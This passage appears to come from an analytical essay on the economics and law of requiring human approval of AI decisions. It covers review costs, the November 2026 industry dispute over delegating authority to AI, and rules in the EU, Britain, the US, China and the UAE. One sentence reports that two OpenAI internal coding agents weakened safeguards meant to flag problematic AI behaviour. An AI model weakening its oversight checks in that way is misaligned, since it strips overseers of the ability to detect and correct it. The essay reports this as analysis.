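Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that the institutions promoting AI may also stifle it. He says central bureaucracies are good at catching up with existing technology, but decentralised competition is better at finding new technology. By 1980 Japanese carworkers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones because their production was tightly coordinated. That coordination became a handicap when computing shifted from hardware to software, because established groups crowded out newcomers.

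Frey sees similar dangers in both leading AI countries. China's government wants to lead in AI, but it steers licences, credit and contracts towards politically reliable companies. Even an innovative start-up such as DeepSeek has to put effort into political alliances. In the United States, established companies lobby for licensing requirements and other rules that keep competitors out, and the largest technology companies have been buying stakes in promising AI start-ups. A rule requiring human approval could also keep competitors out if only large companies can afford the reviewers.

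A country could therefore impose few limits on AI autonomy and still hold AI back.

Some of Frey's evidence is already out of date. He wrote in September 2025 that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70 per cent of the commercial market for language models. A little over a year later, Mills reported that many people saw Anthropic as the leader in AI development, so OpenAI's position was less secure than it looked. Frey also argued that language models tend towards consensus and would not replace human exploration. The mathematical breakthroughs that Mills mentions are strong evidence against this, but Frey's argument about institutions doesn't depend on that claim.

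### Stopping a technology or steering it

Acemoglu is mainly concerned with the direction AI takes. His lecture contrasts AI that makes workers more productive with what he calls excessive automation, where companies replace people even though people would be more cost-effective at current wages. A company might do this because its managers see workers as fallible and dispensable, or because automation lets it keep money it would otherwise have to pay in wages. Excessive automation can make a country poorer as well as more unequal, so a rule that discouraged it could raise output. Such a rule would differ from Francis I's rejection of the railway, because he was not trying to choose between better and worse uses of a technology.

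Acemoglu supports this with earlier work in which he and Pascual Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in America's wage structure since 1980 to automation's uneven effects across groups of workers. That shows automation has changed who earns what, but not whether much of that automation was excessive. He gave the lecture in December 2024, when he thought AI might not be fully ready to replace people. As AI improves, replacing people is inefficient in fewer jobs.

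A human approval rule is also a crude way to change AI's direction. It keeps a person in the decision even when they add nothing, and it doesn't encourage better tools for workers. A government that mainly wanted to change AI's direction could instead pay for research into such tools, or stop taxing labour more heavily than machines.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much to delegate to AI. Mills set out the reasoning of the Anthropic employees who favour handing authority to superintelligent systems. They think that if AI proves better than people at tasks such as curing disease and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep people in control of them. They point to self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars prove safer, people should drive much less.

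Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also imagined AI leading research and instructing human scientists, and a possible economy in which AI distributes resources according to principles that could come from human values. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

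Amodei responded the same day that Mills, in a report for Axios, had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task. He favours more automation in driving, drug design and software, but wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes. According to Castro, Amodei compared the issue to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by the report.

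Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea". On 30 November he and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports building smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Elon Musk said superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", though he has backed technology to enhance human brains so that people can keep up.

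As stated, these positions are close. Everyone quoted from Anthropic and OpenAI endorses some form of human control, and both companies sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. Amodei accused rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with the criticism. The companies all have a commercial interest in delegating work to AI. Mills writes that some AI leaders also worry privately that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash, which gives them a reason to praise human control whatever they believe.

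Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explained the industry's drift towards a handover differently. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said in a Harvard lecture that the industry agrees on this future because people find it inevitable, not because they think it is good. In the lecture, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he urged his audience to reject the assumption that AI will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society.

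## How much is gained by taking people out of the decision?

Premise 1 assumes that keeping people in decisions puts a country at a large disadvantage. If the disadvantage were tiny, the argument over a handover would have little bearing on whether restrictive countries can last. Having a person approve an AI system's decisions takes time and money, and the person may overrule the system when it was right. The person also catches mistakes, and two short calculations show when that benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

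### The cost of waiting

Suppose an AI system takes 10 minutes to prepare a decision and an official takes another 10 to review it. Review doubles the time. If a newer system needs only 1 minute, a reviewed decision takes 11 minutes, eleven times as long as an unreviewed one. When the AI takes *a* minutes and the review takes *r*, the ratio is

$$\frac{a+r}{a}=1+\frac{r}{a}$$

The relative speed gain from dropping the official's review keeps rising as the AI gets faster, even though the official works at the same speed as before. An office that keeps the review now takes 11 minutes per decision instead of 20, and it has fallen further behind only those offices that dropped the review.

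Hiring more officials shortens the queue, but each decision must still wait for its review. One copy of the faster system, running all day and night, could prepare 1,440 decisions a day. An official who spends eight hours a day on ten-minute reviews can complete 48, so each copy would need 30 officials to review its decisions. Requiring a person to review every decision sets a minimum amount of labour per decision, however cheap the AI becomes.

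Even so, ten minutes hardly matters when a drug will spend six years in clinical trials. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI. The scientists also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps much less with laboratory work. A laboratory that stopped having people approve new hypotheses would mostly lengthen its backlog.

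### What a check is worth

Review pays when the mistakes it prevents would have cost more than the review does:

$$e\,d\,L > c$$

Here *e* is the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss that a correction avoids, and *c* the cost of the review. A benefits office might have an AI system that gets 2 per cent of claims wrong. If reviewers notice 45 per cent of the errors and each correction avoids a loss of $3,000, a review prevents $27 of losses on average, which is more than its $15 cost. If a better system gets only 0.5 per cent of claims wrong, the average falls to $6.75 and the office loses money by reviewing claims.

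The numbers are invented, but a detection rate of 45 per cent is realistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

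Reviewers can also cause losses by overruling correct decisions. If officials in the benefits office reverse 1 per cent of the correct decisions, and each reversal costs $3,000, the average review causes $29.40 of losses and prevents $27. The office would then be better off without reviews, even if they were free.

### Cheaper ways to keep a person involved

An office that reviewed one decision in ten would spend an average of 2 minutes per decision instead of 11. If it picked those decisions at random, nine-tenths of the mistakes would never reach a reviewer, and each review would be no more valuable than before. Random sampling is mainly useful for detecting new faults. If a fault starts to spoil 5 per cent of decisions, 100 random reviews have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing it, even if reviewers notice only 45 per cent of the errors in the decisions they review.

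Choosing which cases to review works better. Suppose the benefits system can flag the 10 per cent of claims where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 70 per cent of its mistakes. Reviewing a flagged claim then prevents $189 of losses, while reviewing any other claim prevents about $9, which is less than the review costs.

Swedish researchers tested this kind of targeting in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. Two radiologists ordinarily read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group. A follow-up in 2026 found that 1.55 cancers per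 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the lighter review had not missed more cancers. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the last radiologist was still useful.

If an office can easily undo a decision, it can let the decision take effect and review it afterwards, which removes the delay. Being able to undo the decision also lowers *L*. If the office pays a wrongly refused claimant a week later, the loss might be $300 instead of $3,000, and a review would prevent only $2.70 of losses.

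Requiring approval only for dangerous steps saves the most time in long tasks. If an AI agent takes 20 one-minute steps and a person needs 10 minutes to approve each one, the job takes 220 minutes. If only the one step that could do serious harm needs approval, the job takes 30 minutes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

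All these methods delegate some decisions to AI, so a law that requires human approval for every decision rules them out. A country that permits them restricts AI autonomy only in the decisions that people still approve, but it avoids most of the disadvantage of requiring approval.

### How much AI finishes alone

These calculations matter only where AI can do the work unaided. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architectural drawings and data analysis, which took professionals about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

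That is an enormous improvement in 13 months, but a client who accepted everything unchecked would still get substandard work nearly 60% of the time. If checking a result takes an hour and a professional redoes the failures from scratch, the average project takes about 18 hours of human work instead of 29. Most of the current benefit therefore depends on having someone check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers shorter tasks inside the company. In October, OpenAI's agents finished without any intervention an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent, The Rundown AI reports. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the agents' own improvement could be smaller than these increases.

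Coding agents' success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development". An earlier OpenAI report, covered in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, found that agents seldom did high-level planning and that more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

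OpenAI's researchers could not approve every step their agents took. Each researcher had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent eight hours only supervising them could give each of those hours about ten minutes of attention. Such limited oversight has risks, and EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards that were supposed to flag problematic AI behaviour.

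Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, was more cautious. It found that AI was automating parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be right if AI contributes a great deal to each new model while people still direct the work.

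The best evidence that AI can speed up research while people supervise it comes from Anthropic. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, where "led" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

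Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He writes that if the trend simply continues, fully self-improving AI could arrive in less than a year. If so, the gain from removing supervisors might soon be much larger than it is now. But none of these company figures comes from comparing the same agents with and without human approval, and premise 1 depends on that comparison.

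### AI alone, people alone and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI.

Whether combining people with an AI improved on the better of the two depended on which was better to begin with. In an experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People who are better at the task seem to know when to trust the AI, while weaker ones seem to overrule it when it is right. Combinations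 did worst on decisions and somewhat better on creating content, though only a tenth of the results concerned content.

Medical studies show a similar problem. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Training and better-designed tools can narrow that gap. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a system that compared its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 per cent when it gave it second and 75 per cent with ordinary resources. In both experiments the researchers had already gathered the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

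Wang and colleagues' *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents did office work 88 per cent faster than people but succeeded much less often and sometimes made up data. People who used AI for individual steps worked about 24 per cent faster than without it. Those who handed over whole tasks worked about 18 per cent slower, because they had to check and repair the results. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown has probably shrunk or disappeared.

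OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed to estimate how much time review takes. Its tasks came from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and took them about 404 minutes on average. Assessing an AI's attempt took about 109 minutes, while GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce one. The table applies these times to different success rates, assuming that a professional reviews one attempt and redoes the task if the attempt isn't good enough.

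| Share of AI attempts good enough | Average time with review | Speed-up over a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 71% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | 231 minutes | 1.8 times |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 134 minutes | 3.0 times |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Without review, the speed-up is about 90 times at any success rate. Skipping review with GPT-5 would have meant accepting inferior work on about three tasks in five, so review was clearly worthwhile. With a nearly perfect system, review would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times and prevent hardly any mistakes. Better reviewing tools would help, but even halving the review time would raise that limit only to about 7 times.

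### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But a hospital can't use a discovery until someone has tested it, and a company can't use an agent well until it has reorganised the work around it. If they are right, a permissive country may take years to get most of the gain from delegation, and a restrictive one loses less in the meantime.

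They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected leading agents' papers. These results may soon be out of date. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

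Some of the delay has good reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the use of AI in high-stakes work. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. Other delays are just habit. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, a comment on Kapoor and colleagues, the consultant Neely (2026) says approval chains and procurement rules now limit most organisations more than AI's abilities do, and advises managers to work out which of these still serve a purpose.

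Competition puts pressure on organisations to change. A bank that takes a week to approve a loan will lose customers to one that takes a minute, whether or not its managers want to reorganise. An industry can also change much faster than the typical firm in it. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that nearly all the growth in American retail productivity during the 1990s came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones.

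Competition can still take a long time to have an effect. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. Factories gained most once owners rebuilt them around the new motors. Installing software is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so AI should spread faster, but companies still have to decide who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

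Domestic competition also can't remove a legal duty the way it can remove a habit, because a new bank in a restrictive country has to follow the same human approval rule as the old ones. Pressure to drop the rule has to come from foreign competitors or from companies that lobby to change the law, so the rule can last much longer in industries sheltered from foreign competition than in export industries.

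### Which decisions gain most

Delegating decisions to AI helps most in long chains of fast steps whose results a machine can check. Tests can reject faulty software and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof, so a person who approves each step adds a lot of delay and catches few errors. Mistakes in such work are also often easy to correct. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, many of them with formal versions that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, with little harm to anyone. Defending a computer network or intercepting a missile also leaves little time for approval, but mistakes there can be much harder to undo.

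When decisions are numerous, small and reversible, such as routine refunds or tax queries, leaving them entirely to AI mostly saves reviewers' wages. A restrictive country can save most of that money if its law lets people review only a sample of decisions and any that are flagged.

Ten more minutes hardly matter before a rare, grave decision such as a prison sentence or a planned operation. But if the AI is more accurate than the person who approves its decisions, requiring approval in medicine may lead to deaths, because that person will sometimes overrule it wrongly. A faster reviewer wouldn't help. A hospital could reduce that risk by requiring a second doctor to agree before anyone overrules the system.

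People still add a lot to open-ended work, such as running a long project or choosing what to research, so a country loses little today by keeping them in charge of it. Estimates for this kind of work go out of date fastest, as the Remote Labor Index shows.

A country could exempt fast, machine-checkable work from human approval and keep approval for most other decisions without losing much. AI research is harder to handle this way because much of it is the kind of work that gains most from delegation, but it is also where Amodei worries that systems could improve faster than people can control.

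## What limits do countries set now, and what have they cost?

No major government requires a person to approve everything an AI system decides. Civilian AI laws in late 2026 mostly cover decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as refusing a loan, a job or medical treatment. Even for these decisions, many of the laws require only that a person be able to step in, or be available to hear a complaint afterwards.

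### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A bank may therefore let software alone reject a mortgage applicant only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the applicant contest the decision and have a person intervene.

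The EU's highest court interpreted this rule broadly in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks, argued that it made no decisions because the banks decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. A company can therefore fall under Article 22 even when another company formally makes the final decision.

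The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a rule on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the rule as amended to July 2026, requires developers to make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

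Article 14 requires oversight suited to a system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so a system can generally act without anyone approving each decision, as long as someone monitors it. The exception is AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which governments most want the technology, where two checks are deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

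The act also leaves out military and national security systems altogether, as well as many systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a week before that date. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A company that lawfully sells a system before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

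A law that requires a person to be involved in a decision may also have little effect on the outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. When clerks almost always accept the software's result, requiring their approval costs very little but probably protects very few people.

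Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness alone may not help much if a clerk has only a few minutes per case and must justify every disagreement with the machine.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been free to let software alone make most decisions that seriously affect people. They must tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

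A British bank can now reject applicants automatically and have staff review only the rejections that people dispute. If one rejected applicant in twenty complains, staff review a twentieth of the rejections instead of all of them. But people who don't know they were wrongly rejected, or don't have the energy to argue, never get a review.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. Lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, whether or not software made the decision. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" uses of AI, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

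Some US states go further. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or reduce treatment on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional has to make those decisions, which are the ones most likely to hurt patients, but insurers can still use software to speed up approvals. Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy in August 2025 but allows therapists to use it for administrative work.

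From January 2027, California will also require businesses to warn people before using software to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. In most cases people will be able to opt out, but a business won't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. For a decision to count as human, a reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the power to change the result.

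### China and the United Arab Emirates

Like Europe's, China's 2021 privacy law limits automated decisions. If an automated decision significantly affects someone's interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse the decision if software alone made it. In 2022, the Supreme People's Court instructed judges that AI may assist them but may not decide cases in their place.

In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation and those it may make on its own. Users keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over its actions. That allows a good deal of autonomy, since a user can have the final say without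 approving every step.

The guidelines call for boundaries between these categories but don't specify which decisions belong in each. Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, still considers the division a key regulatory development. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and may require companies to register and test their products and recall faulty ones. Self-assessment and industry rules will mostly govern office work and entertainment.

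China restricts AI autonomy on paper in some fields but is pushing hard to get agents into use quickly in nearly all of them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) links the guidelines to "AI plus", a national campaign to spread AI across the economy. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports a goal of 70 per cent adoption in major industries by 2027. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". An earlier Chinese guide, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, encourages government offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting but warns them against adopting models carelessly.

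In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The systems are meant to manage operations and carry out decisions in real time without human intervention, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. Computer Weekly reported that Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, called AI an "executive partner". The cabinet has since approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office.

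It isn't clear how much the UAE government's AI agents will decide alone. *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes systems that work with "limited human intervention", which could mean anything from an occasional audit to an official signing every refusal. When a private company makes an automated decision that seriously affects someone, the country's 2021 data-protection law lets that person object and ask for a human review, but the law exempts government bodies.

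### Have governments loosened their rules?

Britain has clearly loosened its limits on decisions made by software alone. When the government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in October 2024, it said the bill would improve public services and add about £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That is roughly 0.03 per cent of British output a year, and the estimate covers the whole bill, including digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables. Ministers wanted growth, but they had no evidence that a rival was pulling ahead because it let software decide alone.

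The EU's postponement is harder to interpret. The regulation attributes it to late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities and the risk of much higher costs for companies. It mentions competitiveness elsewhere, as a reason to help companies that must comply with several laws at once. The EU has not abandoned the requirements, which are now due to apply to listed uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

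The European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law. Under the proposal, a company could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have had doubts too: EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change.

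The governments agreed a common position on the package in October 2026, but they can't start negotiating a final law until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Article 22 therefore still applies as it did in 2018.

Competition was an explicit reason for the EU's Digital Omnibus. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes an Irish minister, Thomas Byrne, who said that the measures would cut compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation". The Commission promoted the package as saving €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. That is about 0.03 per cent of the EU's annual output. The estimate leaves out products that companies never launched, so the rules may cost much more than the paperwork does, but a saving of this size is little evidence that they endanger the economy.

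Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, offer another explanation in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). They trace parts of the proposals to lobbying by large technology companies, with help from the Trump administration. If they are right, the EU was responding more to pressure from companies and a foreign government than to fear of falling behind. Such pressure can make a country give up a policy even if the policy costs it very little. Both explanations may be partly true, since a lobbyist's most useful argument is that the rules are making Europe uncompetitive.

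The American federal government has been the most explicit about foreign rivals. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself can't repeal them. Colorado had already postponed its broad AI law earlier that year, after its governor worried publicly about the effect on innovation.

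But California and Illinois introduced new restrictions during the same period. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a place can restrict some uses of AI and still lead in building it. Their success doesn't show that the restrictions are harmless, because these companies sell worldwide and California's rules affect only a small part of their business.

Most governments that have loosened their rules did so before anyone had measured what the rules cost. Like Sweden when it decided to build railways as war broke out far away, they acted more on expectations than on results. But their changes are much weaker evidence than Sweden's that countries imitate rivals under threat, because none of these governments abandoned human review. Britain moved the review to after the decision, and the EU postponed the date its requirement takes effect.

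### What Italy lost by blocking ChatGPT

The best-studied restriction on modern AI lasted four weeks. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that the chatbot gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children from using it. A fault had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details earlier that month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

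The ban was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Compared with output elsewhere, Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

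Italians also quickly found ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky combined data from other countries to estimate how Italians would have behaved without the ban. Compared with that estimate, Italians searched much more for tools that disguise a user's location, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that the disruption came largely from the time people spent adapting. Italians could also still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology.

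Losing half of two days' work amounts to one working day, or about 0.4 per cent of a year's output. Even that may be too high. In a later version of the study, with daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no general collapse. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, possibly because they had been wasting time on wrong suggestions that an expert would have spotted at once. Experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks.

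Shareholders seem to have taken the ban more seriously. Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors compared Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI with those whose work was less exposed. During the ban, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 9 per cent less, and the difference was larger for small and young companies. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, a sign that investors had less information.

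A 9 per cent loss is too large to reflect only a month without ChatGPT. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6 per cent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules on AI generally, so the loss is better evidence of their fears than of the ban's cost to Italy. Something else may also have depressed the shares of technology-heavy companies that month, which is a serious possibility when all the evidence comes from one country and four weeks.

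ChatGPT was four months old and often wrong when Italy blocked it in 2023, and the loss was small. Companies now rely on AI for far more of their work, so the same ban today would do much more damage.

The ban is an even poorer guide to rules that require human approval. It took ChatGPT away altogether, whereas an approval rule would have let programmers keep using it and check its code, as most of them had to do anyway. An approval rule would also be harder to evade secretly. A programmer can get around a ban by turning on a VPN, but a bank that secretly lets software reject applicants leaves records that a regulator or a court can demand. It is easier to comply in name only, as the Polish clerks in effect did.

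### What the GDPR cost

The GDPR has lasted much longer, so economists could study its slower effects. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

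Nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so when half as many appear, some of the missing ones would have been popular. The estimated loss is therefore larger than if only obviously bad apps had vanished. But developers all over the world sell to Europeans, so there is no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and other changes to Google's store in 2018 could have contributed to the fall. The estimate also doesn't include the value of privacy.

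Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied companies in 61 countries and compared those more and less exposed to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, through sales to the EU. Exposure reduced profits by about 8 per cent and sales by about 2 per cent. The largest technology companies were almost unaffected, while small ones were hurt most. Frey later warned of the same pattern in AI.

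Foreign companies with European customers also had to comply, so part of the cost fell outside the EU. A large market can shift some of the cost of its rules abroad in this way, which makes it less likely to fall behind. A small country has less power to do this because foreign companies can stop selling there.

A third study, by Mert Demirer and colleagues, found that two years after the law took effect, European companies stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 per cent less computing. The difference could matter more for AI than it did for earlier software, because developers need data to train their models.

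These losses are considerable, but Article 22 is only one of the law's 99 articles. Most of the lost apps and profits resulted from duties that apply whether or not a person makes the decisions, such as asking for consent and documenting data use. None of these studies isolates the cost of keeping a person involved. Like the Italian ban, they show the effects of limits on use or on data, and a country could adopt strict human approval rules without imposing either.

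When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an organisation using a high-risk system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the law required it. At Europe's average labour cost, that pays for about four to six weeks of one person's time, or roughly 900 to 1,400 ten-minute reviews. This would be enough to review every decision in an office that makes a few hundred a year, but less than 1 per cent in one that makes a million. The estimate is plausible for monitoring a system, which is what Article 14 generally requires, but far too low for approving every decision a busy system makes. Nobody can check the forecast against experience until the rule applies.

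### Do strict countries use less AI?

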